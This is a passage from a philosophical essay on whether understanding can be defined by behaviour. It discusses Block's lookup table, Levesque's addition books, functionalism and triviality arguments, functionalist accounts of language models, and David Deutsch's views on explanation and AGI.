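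One reply to Block is that Turing was not offering a definition. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing's claim that a machine which does well in the game thinks only needed to be true in the actual world. This is a reasonable defence of Turing, but it does not help anyone who wants a behavioural definition of understanding.

Such a person could instead question how reliable our intuition is that Block's machine has the intelligence of a toaster. When we imagine the machine, we probably picture a short program with something like a telephone directory. Nobody has experience of a table with 10^1699 entries that covers everything Aunt Bertha would say about anything. Our intuition may come from small tables, which behave stupidly as well as working simply, so it is weak evidence about a table that behaves perfectly.

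However, some small tables behave perfectly within their limits. The list of a hundred totals gives the right answer for every n from 1 to 100, and hardly anyone would say it adds. This example supports Block's view without requiring an impossible machine. A behaviourist can reply that the list has no entry for n = 101 and so lacks the general ability to add.

### Twenty ten-digit numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque examines this reply with a harder sum. Someone who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until the twentieth leads to an entry that gives the total. Levesque agrees that this person is not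 adding. But the book would need 10^200 entries, so it cannot exist. A partial book with 10^20 entries would have only a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

Book B is pamphlet-length and has a table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures for adding the columns from right to left. If the rightmost column comes to 93, for example, the person writes 3 and carries 9. Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B has learnt to add.

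He aimed this example at John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Levesque argues that once a table is too big, the only way to get the totals is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He would call any such procedure addition, even a strange one. In 1962, for instance, Karatsuba and Ofman published a method of multiplying long numbers that looks very different from the school method and needs far fewer steps, but it is still multiplication. Levesque thinks an unrestricted conversation in Chinese would be even harder to fake than these sums.

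Levesque's criterion depends on general competence as well as size. He also describes a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers. In his view, someone who uses it repeatedly to work through a list, keeping track of what to carry, is adding in an unusual way, with ten billion "digits" instead of ten, but someone who uses it once to total two numbers is not adding. The first person's procedure would work for lists of any length, and Book B would need about one more page to handle numbers of any length.

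Levesque concludes that Turing was right to focus on behaviour, but general competence seems to depend partly on process. In the room he describes, both books would produce the same totals for every permitted list, but they differ in how they could be extended. More paper would help someone using Book B to sum longer numbers, whereas Book A would only gain blank pages.

Block made a similar point about conversation. His machine can talk only until its table runs out, but nobody could pass a five-hundred-year test either, because people die. To say that people could go on indefinitely with unlimited time and memory, we have to distinguish their memory from the mechanisms that process language, which is the kind of theory behaviourists wanted to avoid. Even if what someone would do with more memory is still a disposition, as a behaviourist could insist, we need to know something about how a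 system works to tell whether we have given it more memory or a new ability.

### The programs that remain

Levesque's two books also illustrate why computer scientists care more about how a program's needs grow than about its size at any one moment. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n^2 steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Doubling the length of a conversation, however, squares the number of inputs a lookup table has to cover. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that a gap like this is more than a practical one. He compares it to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

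Aaronson thinks that our ordinary idea of knowledge already depends on the distinction between efficient and inefficient methods. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, but nobody would have said that we knew it. Aaronson explains the difference by saying that we have an efficient way to write out the digits of the first number but not the second. If knowing something often means being able to work it out in a reasonable time, then a limit on resources may belong in an account of understanding for reasons unrelated to Block's machine.

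Aaronson also uses the table to correct the common mistake of thinking that passing the Turing test could be uncomputable. Any human conversation has a finite length, so a finite table could in principle supply one side of it. Anyone who thinks that no computer could pass the test therefore has to argue that a program would need impossible resources. Nobody has proved this, and Aaronson sees little prospect of a proof with current mathematics.

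Several critics of Searle go further and argue that a compact program could pass the Turing test only if it contained representations of abstract concepts and ways of learning and reasoning, as we would expect of a mind. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to say that efficiency could make the difference between a program that has a mind and one that doesn't.

His caution seems justified. The size argument rules out tables that cover every conversation, but it leaves a huge variety of compact programs and does not show which of them understand. Levesque can say that every compact procedure in his room adds because we already know what addition is. We have no such account of understanding. Even Book B does not provide much understanding. Levesque points out that someone could follow it without connecting the symbols with counting, or even with numbers. That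 person would know how to add but might not know why the method works.

Block described some compact programs that he thought were arguably unintelligent. One simulates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. It needs an enormous amount of computing, but it could converse for a decade with much the same apparatus as for an hour, because it keeps solving the same equations. Other versions simulate the person's neurons, or use a complete psychological theory of the person to work out what that person would say. Block thought it far from obvious that deducing someone's thoughts from a description of their mind is thinking.

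These examples are much less persuasive than the table. Block himself warned that intuitions about them are easy to manipulate, and Shieber reports that in 2002 Block said his claim about these simulations went too far. The processing in a simulated brain is certainly not elementary, so it does not have the fault that Block found in the table machine. He needed a different reason for calling such systems unintelligent, and in a footnote he suggested that their inner states do not cause one another in the same pattern as our mental states do.

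## Functionalism: understanding as causal organisation

Block's footnote about simulated people relied on the functionalist idea that mental states cause one another in a characteristic pattern. Functionalists define a belief, a pain or a case of understanding by its role in this pattern, which consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with the system's other states.

Many ordinary words describe things by what they do. Block (2007) observes in *What Is Functionalism?* that anything that lifts the valves in the right kind of engine is a valve-lifter, whatever its shape. "Camshaft", by contrast, describes a structure, and a camshaft is just one device that can lift the valves. Functionalists think "pain" and "belief" are more like "valve-lifter" than "camshaft".

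### A vending machine with two states

Block explains the idea with a Coke machine. MIT lecture notes (2010) describe a version that sells a Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine is in S1 and a customer puts in a nickel. Nothing comes out, but the machine moves to S2. A second nickel produces a Coke and returns the machine to S1. If the second coin is a dime, the customer also gets a nickel in change.

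The table has no information about what S1 and S2 are made of, so they need a different kind of definition. A machine is in S2 if it has two states, X and Y, that work as follows, and it is now in Y. In X, a nickel produces nothing and leads to Y, while a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine in X. In Y, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel, and either coin leads to X. Each state is defined partly through the other, but the definition isn't circular because it introduces both at once. To understand it, a reader needs to know only what nickels, dimes and Cokes are.

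No functionalist believes that a Coke machine wants anything, although being in S1 resembles wanting a dime and being in S2 resembles wanting a nickel. Functionalists claim that a set of relations like the machine's, but vastly more complicated, could define a real desire.

S2 could be a raised lever, an electric charge or a pencil mark on an attendant's card. Block points out that the machine's parts could be scattered around the world and communicate by radio. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and Putnam and Jerry Fodor used it to argue against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. If they are right, understanding doesn't require a brain.

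A behaviourist could describe the Coke machine almost as well by saying that a machine in S2 is disposed to give a Coke for a nickel. But functionalists think S2 is a real state, which the first nickel causes and which helps cause the machine to give a Coke. Ryle thought that when we attribute a disposition, we only say what would happen in certain circumstances. Mental states also produce behaviour in combination. People who want an ice cream will reach for one only if they recognise it as ice cream and don't have a stronger desire to lose weight. A behavioural definition of the desire would therefore have to mention other mental states.

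For a functionalist, passing the Turing test is evidence of understanding but does not define it. Getting a Coke for a nickel is good evidence that the machine was in S2, but a person hiding inside could have handed out the can. Similarly, Block's lookup table could give the right replies without the right organisation.

The table also shows that a fact about a machine's organisation can be known before the machine runs. An engineer can work out from the table that a machine in S2 is holding five cents towards the next Coke, even if nobody has ever put a coin in. This is a very small example of what Deutsch wanted for understanding.

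### Where the roles come from

To define understanding in this way, functionalists need a theory that lists its causes and effects. They disagree about where to get one.

In the 1960s Putnam proposed that mental states are the states in a machine table, although he preferred a table that gives probabilities instead of fixed results. In the simplest version, which Block describes in *Troubles with Functionalism*, each mental state is a state of the whole machine. This makes understanding hard to define, because two people who both understand why the moon has phases may differ in nearly everything else they think. Their total states would then be different, so a definition of understanding has to pick out something narrower that they share.

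David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong took the roles from everyday psychology. Building on work by Frank Ramsey, Lewis joins what everybody knows about mental states into one long sentence and replaces each mental term with a variable, so that the resulting definitions contain no mental terms. Block illustrates this with a deliberately silly theory in which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. On this theory, people are in pain if they have a state that is caused by pin pricks and that causes both loud noises and another state that causes a wrinkled brow.

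An everyday theory of understanding might begin with the observations that following a good explanation usually produces understanding, and that understanding removes puzzlement and enables people to answer questions about similar cases. The abilities on Hills's list would supply much of the rest. In this theory they would be effects of understanding, whereas on the ability view they are what understanding is.

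Fodor and others took the roles from scientific psychology instead, a position called psychofunctionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives Fodor's example of the decay of memory traces. Psychologists posit this process to explain forgetting, and they identify it by what it does and how stress affects it, not by its chemistry. A psychofunctional definition of understanding would first require a good scientific theory of how people understand things, and it could include details that nobody would discover by reflecting on the everyday concept.

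Functionalists also disagree about whether pain is the brain state that plays the causal role, as Lewis and Armstrong thought, or the property of having some state that plays it, as Putnam and Fodor thought. Block argues that Lewis and Armstrong must still say that what all pains have in common is their role. The same would apply to understanding, so the dispute matters little to whether different algorithms could produce it.

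### How much detail the roles include

Which algorithms fill a role depends on how detailed the description of the role is. The three programs that add up the numbers from 1 to n, for n up to 100, show this. If the role is to return the right total, the loop, the formula and the stored list all fill it. If the role is to work out the total by arithmetic, the list no longer qualifies. If the role requires a running total that grows with each step, only the loop qualifies.

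Block calls a theory "liberal" if it attributes minds to things that don't have them, and "chauvinist" if it denies minds to things that do. Everyday psychology is likely to be liberal because it leaves out so much. Block suggests that even the economy of Bolivia might have states that interact in the required way. Psychofunctionalism is more likely to be chauvinist, since a Martian whose thoughts followed roughly the same pattern as ours could differ from us in the details. Machine functionalism can be either, depending on how detailed the table is.

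At the coarsest level of description, functionalism becomes behaviourism. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, cites a theorem that any two machine tables with the same input-output behaviour have a common simplest version, which merges states that could never lead to different outputs. If only the simplest table mattered, any two systems that behaved alike would have the same mental states. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly treats states as equivalent if they would produce the same future behaviour for every possible series of inputs. It accepts that, at this level of description, a complete lookup table realises the same abstract machine as the system it copies. Anyone who agrees with Block about the lookup table will want a finer description.

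The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted to compare systems at a very fine grain. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also compute those outputs in the same way. According to a university teaching discussion of his work, *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, he required the programs to match exactly, but not the hardware. The same loop run on a laptop and on a Tinkertoy computer is therefore strongly equivalent, while a loop and a formula that give the same results are only weakly equivalent. A related discussion, *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, concludes that a chess computer is a valid model of a human player's thinking only if it runs the same algorithm as the player. Most artificial intelligence would fail this requirement.

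However, Pylyshyn's requirement is about when a program explains human thinking. A chess computer that uses an unusual method may be a poor model of a grandmaster and still play excellent chess. A machine that isn't strongly equivalent to us doesn't understand things the way we do, but it may still understand them. Even two people who understand the sum from 1 to 100 may not be strongly equivalent, if one thinks of columns of numbers and the other of a staircase of blocks. Strong equivalence therefore seems too strict as a definition of understanding, while weak equivalence ignores process altogether. A functionalist needs a criterion between the two, and functionalism in general doesn't specify one.

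### Whether a rock computes everything

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which organisation a system has, an assumption Putnam came to doubt. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary physical system that is open to its surroundings, such as a rock, carries out every finite computation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which uses a descendant of this argument against computational theories of mind, points out that Putnam had done more than any other philosopher to establish the view he was rejecting.

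Suppose we want to show that, from 12:00 to 12:07, a rock runs a program that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and other influences constantly change the rock in tiny ways, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires. The same method works for any other sequence.

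The philosopher John Searle argued similarly that his wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that someone who knew the right mapping could, in principle, connect a monitor to a rock and display a picture. If these arguments work, a rock has whatever computational organisation we choose, and functionalists who define understanding by that organisation have to say that the rock understands everything we do.

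Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping describes only what happened to the rock on one occasion. If a bird had landed on it at 12:03, it might have entered a physical state that the mapping doesn't cover. To carry out a program, a system has to move from A to B whenever it is in A, in more or less any circumstances. It must also be able to make transitions that a particular run doesn't use. A customer who buys a Coke with two nickels uses only two of the four entries in the table, but a real Coke machine would have given change if the second coin had been a dime.

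Chalmers noticed that this reply isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With a suitable mapping, this object satisfies even the stricter conditions for any program that takes no input. He answered that such programs are too simple to describe a mind, because people could have responded differently if something else had happened to them.

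Programs with inputs are harder to find in a rock, because a rock doesn't respond to inputs with the right outputs. Putnam's argument about these programs is more modest, but it is a greater threat to a functionalist account of understanding. He claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs can count as having the right inner organisation, so that functionalism implies behaviourism. Chalmers found that this is nearly true of simple machine tables. If a system has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, it carries out every such table that fits its behaviour. For example, one program might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first would count as carrying out the second. In the same way, a stored list of totals could count as running the loop if it waited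 as long as the loop takes before answering.

### States with parts

Chalmers's solution was to divide each state into parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values, one for each part, and the rules specify how each part's next value depends on the current values and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values.

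The loop has two important parts, a counter and a running total. After it has added 1, 2 and 3, the counter is at 3 and the total is 6. At the next step they become 4 and 10. If somebody changed the 6 to 20 before that step, the next total would be 24, and the answer for n = 100 would be 5,064 instead of 5,050. The stored list has no region that behaves like this running total, so it isn't running the loop, even if it keeps a record of its inputs. The two programs have the same input-output function, but their organisations differ objectively.

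Chalmers admits that some strange counterexamples remain. If every part of a system recorded the previous state of every other part, we could again map the system onto any computation that fitted its behaviour. A three-part system like this would grow about 5 × 10^47 times larger within a hundred steps, so it could not exist for long. Chalmers still thinks a definition should exclude it, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He seems right to want it excluded, since Block did not let behaviourists ignore his lookup table just because it was too big to build.

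A different objection is that it is odd for unused possibilities to matter at all. Chalmers mentions that the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking a connection that a system isn't using could change its conscious experience. Bishop also rejects Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. The objection has some force for experience, which seems to depend on what is happening now, but much less for understanding, which on most accounts has a lot to do with what someone could say about other cases. For example, a recording of a lecture on the moon's phases contains the right words but can't answer a listener's questions.

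The problem has returned in research on neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes that a network carries out an algorithm if the two can be mapped so that intervening on the network has the same effects as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Changing the running total from 6 to 20 is a similar intervention. But the proposal doesn't require each part of the algorithm to have its own region of the network, because trained networks tend to spread one piece of information across many units.

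This flexibility creates a problem. Geiger and colleagues report a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, if we allow any mapping, a network that solves a task carries out every algorithm for that task, given a few conditions such as being large enough. This is very close to Putnam's modest claim. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even the strange mappings as genuine, and they doubt that we could demand a better explanation of one fixed behaviour in one system. But they add that not every such mapping is deeply explanatory, because we usually also want to predict what the system will do with new inputs. A contrived mapping probably won't help with this, unlike one that fits how the system itself works. For example, a child may be able to say whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child really uses these three comparisons,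 the same method should work when arrows replace the faces.

A functionalist could build this into the definition by counting only mappings that predict new cases well. Geiger and colleagues think the choice of mapping depends partly on what we want to explain, which may worry anyone who wants understanding to be a plain fact about the system. But whether a prediction is correct does not depend on what we want to explain. The triviality arguments show that a functional definition needs to restrict what counts as having the organisation, but they do not refute functionalism.

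### Functionalist accounts of language models

Some philosophers have applied these theories to current AI systems, though more often to belief than to understanding. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as English sentences. Its main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

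Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini get different results from different versions of functionalism. On Lewis's version, the agents seem to have beliefs and desires, since their designers arranged for the stored sentences to work roughly as everyday psychology describes. Putnam's version leaves open whether they do. Psychofunctionalism may rule it out, because the agents' inner workings differ so much from ours. The choice of level can therefore determine whether the agents count as having beliefs and desires, even when everyone agrees about how the system works.

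*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's outputs are consistent enough to fit a single underlying set of beliefs. Attributing beliefs to early models was not always useful, but doing so for highly capable models predicts their behaviour well. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. Most functionalists would want to know what inside the model produces the consistency, since accurate predictions of behaviour do not show that any internal state has the right causal role.

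In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) say they think understanding is a matter of grasping connections. They distinguish three kinds, each with its own internal organisation. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing through a single internal representation. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it links such representations into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them. Beckmann and Queloz argue that research on networks' inner computations has found organisation of all three kinds.

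This is much closer to a functional definition of understanding than anything in Putnam or Lewis. It also allows for models' use of several mechanisms side by side, some of them shallow, so a model, like a person, may understand one thing and merely remember another. But the third kind seems weaker than understanding why. A network that replaced a hundred stored totals with the formula n(n+1)/2 would have made progress without necessarily grasping why the formula works.

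Critics object that such organisation isn't what people usually mean by understanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants that language models have "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have unified beliefs or human-like understanding, which it describes as embodied and experiential. Functional understanding in this sense is an ability, so a functionalist could agree that it isn't enough. The disagreement is about experience. If a body or conscious experience helps people to explain things, its contribution is part of the causal role, and a functionalist can ask whether something else could make the same contribution. If it makes no difference to what they can explain, it is hard to see why understanding the moon's phases should require it.

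### The missing theory

Functionalism doesn't imply that a program could understand anything. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), people often confuse functionalism with computational functionalism, the narrower view that the relevant roles are computational. If some of the roles depended on a process that no computer could carry out, functionalism could still be true, but no program would have the organisation needed for understanding. Deutsch's question about algorithms therefore depends on the narrower view.

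Even the narrower view gives only the form of an answer, because Lewis's method turns a theory of mental states into definitions of them, but someone has to supply the theory. We can write out the Coke machine's table because we already know what selling a Coke involves. A table for general understanding would have to cover how someone arrives at an explanation that nobody has thought of before, and we can say little about this using everyday psychology except that the idea occurred to them.

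## David Deutsch's view: understanding as a special kind of program

Deutsch thinks that the ability to create new explanations separates people from every program written so far. In his view, nobody can program this ability yet because nobody has a good enough theory of it. He agrees with functionalists that a mind doesn't need a brain, but argues that no list of correct outputs could define the ability. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, he wrote that nobody can specify it the way they can specify every other attribute of a program.

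Deutsch calls a system with this ability a universal explainer, meaning that it can create and understand any explanation that anything could understand. He thinks people are universal explainers and that a machine could be one too. He usually calls such a machine an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. His case rests on a fact about computers, the philosopher Karl Popper's theory of knowledge, and a guess that the ability comes all at once rather than by degrees.

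### Why some program must be able to understand

In the version of his essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch derives the universality of computation from the laws of physics. Universality means that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run some program that imitates anything those laws require an object to do, as closely as we like. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does, including understanding why the moon has phases.

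Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about the essay, mentions a shorter argument that if a brain can do it, a machine should be able to as well. But that machine might need unusual parts, whereas Deutsch wants a program for an ordinary computer.

His claim is also stronger than the thesis usually attributed to Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Turing's thesis is that a Turing machine, his simple model of a computer, can compute any function for which there is an effective method. A person can follow such a method without insight or ingenuity. Nobody knows whether brains find explanations by an effective method, so Turing's thesis does not settle whether a program could find them too. Deutsch's version covers all physical objects, including brains.

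In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Joseph Walker asked Deutsch to defend this. Deutsch said he had proved that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that a physical object can, and that an ordinary universal computer can compute the same functions. The proof relies on quantum theory, so someone who thinks brains use physics beyond quantum theory could reject it. Deutsch finds that idea implausible and says most researchers in his field agree.

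The argument shows that a suitable program exists, but not how to write it. One candidate is Block's particle-by-particle simulation of a person. If Deutsch is right, this program would understand whatever the person understands. But a programmer could write it knowing a great deal of physics and nothing about understanding, so it would not help anyone recognise other programs that understand. Deutsch told Walker that a universal computer mainly lacks knowledge. People can program it to speak any language, but it doesn't come with one.

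Deutsch applies this view to himself. In an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about the transporter in *Star Trek*. Deutsch answered that he was nothing except a program running in his brain, and that if the program stopped there and ran somewhere else, he would simply have travelled.

Minds as Deutsch describes them are algorithms in the loose sense of a definite step-by-step procedure, but he doesn't think they are algorithms in the mathematical sense. He told the psychologist Steven Pinker that a mathematical algorithm has to halt once it has computed the function it was meant to compute. A physicist who works on an unsolved problem for a year may come back with a solution, with nothing, or with the news that the problem is insoluble. Pinker replied that the physicist's brain could still be running an algorithm for human thought, though not one for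 that problem, and they agreed that the difference was mostly a matter of words.

### Guessing and criticising

Popper thought that people gain knowledge by guessing and then looking for faults in their guesses, rather than by deriving it from experience. Deutsch applies this to nearly everything people learn. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he describes a prehistoric person watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy a complicated activity like this, the watcher has to know what each step is for. Nobody can see a purpose, so the watcher has to guess it, and needs a way to correct the guess because most first guesses are wrong.

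Deutsch believes that people had this ability for hundreds of thousands of years while inventing almost nothing, because their cultures trained children never to depart from tradition. This history is speculative, but if it is correct, a whole population can have general understanding while its members produce hardly any explanations that are new to the others.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details spoils it. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different reason for leaving would have explained it just as well. The modern explanation is harder to vary because it depends on the tilt of the Earth's axis, which makes each hemisphere lean towards the sun for part of the year.

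*Book Review*, a discussion of the book on the internet forum LessWrong, points out that testability isn't enough to make an explanation good. The Persephone myth is testable, since it suggests that winter comes to the whole world at once. But a believer who heard about Australian summers could easily have added a detail to the story to explain them.

Good explanations often apply to more than the case that prompted them. Deutsch calls this their reach, and *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) connects reach to the range of inputs for which a model predicts correctly. The formula for the sum of the first n numbers has more reach than the stored list of totals, and the pairing argument has more than either.

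Deutsch infers from Popper's theory that anything that thinks, whether biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and criticising. In his view, understanding therefore requires this process but not any particular hardware, and presumably not any particular algorithm. Two programs could both understand while using different methods of guessing and criticising.

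However, it is not clear what makes a step in a program a guess or a criticism. A program that strings random words together and deletes the ungrammatical results produces candidates and rejects some of them, but nobody would say it understands anything. Deutsch doesn't claim to have the answer. In the Oxford Martin School text, he says a single idea may be all that is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

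Deutsch recalls in the 2012 essay that he had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with "19", yet wasn't surprised when years began with "20". He uses this to argue against the idea that people learn by assuming the future will be like the past. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, another LessWrong discussion, critics replied that only a very naive statistical method would go wrong here, since a method given every year from 1900 to 1999 could detect that when a digit goes from 9 to 0, the digit to its left goes up by one.

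The critics are probably right about the calendar. They also mention Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours simple ones that fit the data. This is awkward for Deutsch, who says that Bayesian methods, which adjust the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can't produce new hypotheses. Solomonoff induction doesn't need to, because it starts with all of them. But the full scheme would need unlimited computing power, and the hypotheses it favours only have to predict the data, not explain it. For example, the formula n(n+1)/2 gives every total correctly but doesn't explain why any of them is correct.

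*The Beginning of Infinity*, a Physics Today review of Deutsch's book of the same name, calls it deeply problematic to deny that evidence can make a scientific law more probable. Deutsch thinks probability is the wrong thing to measure. In a passage quoted in *The Worldview of David Deutsch*, he points out that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they contain some understanding of the world. This is a good reason not to equate understanding with having probable beliefs. It doesn't show that evidence never makes a law more probable, but Deutsch's account of understanding doesn't seem to depend on that.

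### The temperature converter and dark matter

Deutsch has two arguments against defining understanding by behaviour. One begins with a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A customer could specify this program by listing the correct outputs, which would take 1,001 entries for temperatures from −50°C to 50°C in steps of a tenth of a degree. The programmer could store the list or use a formula (multiply by 9, divide by 5 and add 32), and the customer should be happy with either.

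Suppose the customer instead wants a program that finds a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity seems to hold galaxies together. If the customer lists the acceptable explanations, somebody must already have thought of them, so a program that prints one hasn't created anything. Deutsch concludes that only an algorithm with the right functionality will suffice, but writing that algorithm is what the customer wanted the programmers to do.

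This is convincing for lists, but one can also specify an output by describing a check it has to pass. A customer can ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 without knowing that the answer is 83 and 97. Similarly, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line without a list of acceptable proofs.

A critic in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* proposed a similar approach to dark matter. A program could generate hypotheses at random, work out what they imply and discard any that conflict with existing measurements. It might be very slow, but no person would have to judge the results.

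But useless hypotheses would pass. One is that dark matter is whatever produces exactly the extra gravity that astronomers have measured, exactly where they have measured it. This agrees with all the data but explains no more than a stored list of totals does. The customer could also require the hypothesis to be simple, or to predict something new, but each of these conditions is a guess about what makes an explanation good, and it might be wrong. Deutsch follows Popper in holding that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth.

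The history of astronomy supports Deutsch's view. In the 1840s astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and they soon found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but it turned out not to exist. Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Neither a fixed rule in favour of unseen planets nor a fixed rule against them would have worked in both cases.

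The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports a related argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. AI models typically learn by reducing the gap between their predictions and the results. Newton's physics left almost no gap to reduce, so Zahavy thinks such a model would have invented an extra planet, as astronomers did.

Still, once Einstein had thought of his theory, it would have done well on many reasonable checks. Even without a perfect criterion, a customer can ask for an explanation that good physicists would accept after long criticism. Deutsch could object that this works only because the physicists understand explanations. He argues similarly that nobody can automate the Turing test without already knowing how to write a program that thinks, because the judges need the ability they are testing for.

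That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a program automatically to pass such a test, but it is less serious for the definition. "Can produce explanations that good judges would accept" still describes outputs, although it would be circular if we could identify good judges only by knowing what understanding is. The dark-matter argument shows that a programmer could not work out from such a description what to write. Those who define understanding as an ability can accept that, because they never claimed to say how to build it.

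### Whether creativity is search

Another objection on LessWrong was that creativity is "just search". On this view, inventors look through possibilities and use their experience of similar problems to decide where to look. Chess beginners consider many moves, most of them terrible, while grandmasters rely more on memory.

A search also needs a way of recognising what it is looking for. Given an enormous amount of time, a program could print every possible passage of 1,000 characters. If a good explanation of dark matter fits in that length, the program would eventually print it, but somebody would have to pick it out. Another participant in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* compared saying "just search" to saying that dark matter is just physics, which is true but doesn't help.

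Deutsch accepts that the quest for understanding is a search in the broadest sense, but he denies that it has a fixed goal. Since Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved chess programs by confining them more and more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate or a draw. People can instead choose the most interesting move, invent a new game or decide not to play. Deutsch thinks an AGI would need the same freedom.

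His reason is that nobody can tell in advance which ideas a problem will require. He asked Walker and Pinker to imagine someone in 1900 predicting what knowledge would be needed to generate electricity in 2000. Nobody would have expected the answer to involve uranium. A machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

Pinker asked why a system with no limits on its ideas should also have no limits on its goals. It might work on generating electricity, think about anything relevant, including uranium, and never adopt another goal. Deutsch replied that it would have to choose between steam, chemistry and sunlight, and that it would need values it could change to make that choice. But this is a choice about how to reach the goal, so Deutsch's reply doesn't really answer Pinker.

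A better answer might be that people sometimes have to replace the problem itself. An astronomer whose only goal was to find Vulcan would never have succeeded. An astronomer who wanted to explain Mercury's orbit could have stopped looking for Vulcan, and one with wider interests might have noticed a problem that nobody had mentioned. General understanding therefore seems to require broad goals that leave room for new problems. It is much less clear whether it requires the freedom to abandon every goal. Deutsch appears to think it does, since he told Pinker that a creative system can't be obedient.

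### A brain in a vat

The other argument against behavioural definitions uses a traditional thought experiment in which scientists keep a living brain in a vat and temporarily disconnect all its inputs and outputs. Deutsch says the brain is still thinking, feeling and creating explanations, so these abilities can't consist only of relations between inputs and outputs.

This refutes anyone who identifies thinking with a system's visible behaviour. But Ryle compared intelligence to brittleness, and a glass is still brittle when it is packed safely in a box. The disconnected brain would answer questions if scientists reconnected it, so it has kept its abilities. Block's improved behaviourist definition already allows for this because it refers to a capacity.

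The vat is a harder case for a behaviourist account of particular thoughts. One disconnected brain might be working out the pairing argument while another is frozen. Both may have the general capacity to understand, if the second would recover when thawed, but only the first is thinking. A behaviourist could say that the first brain would report the pairing argument if someone reconnected it now. That is true, but the natural explanation is that it had been thinking about the argument. Thinking then looks like the cause of the readiness to speak, as functionalists say, rather than the readiness itself.

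A behaviourist must also explain what counts as reconnecting a brain. Giving it a way to speak is different from attaching a device that thinks for it, and to tell these apart we have to know something about what the brain was already doing. Block raised a similar problem about giving people more memory.

In a 2012 reply to Deutsch, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described the vat case as the Chinese room in reverse. The man in Searle's room seems to behave correctly without understanding, while the brain in the vat understands but doesn't show it in behaviour. Someone who distrusts intuitions about the room might also distrust intuitions about the vat.

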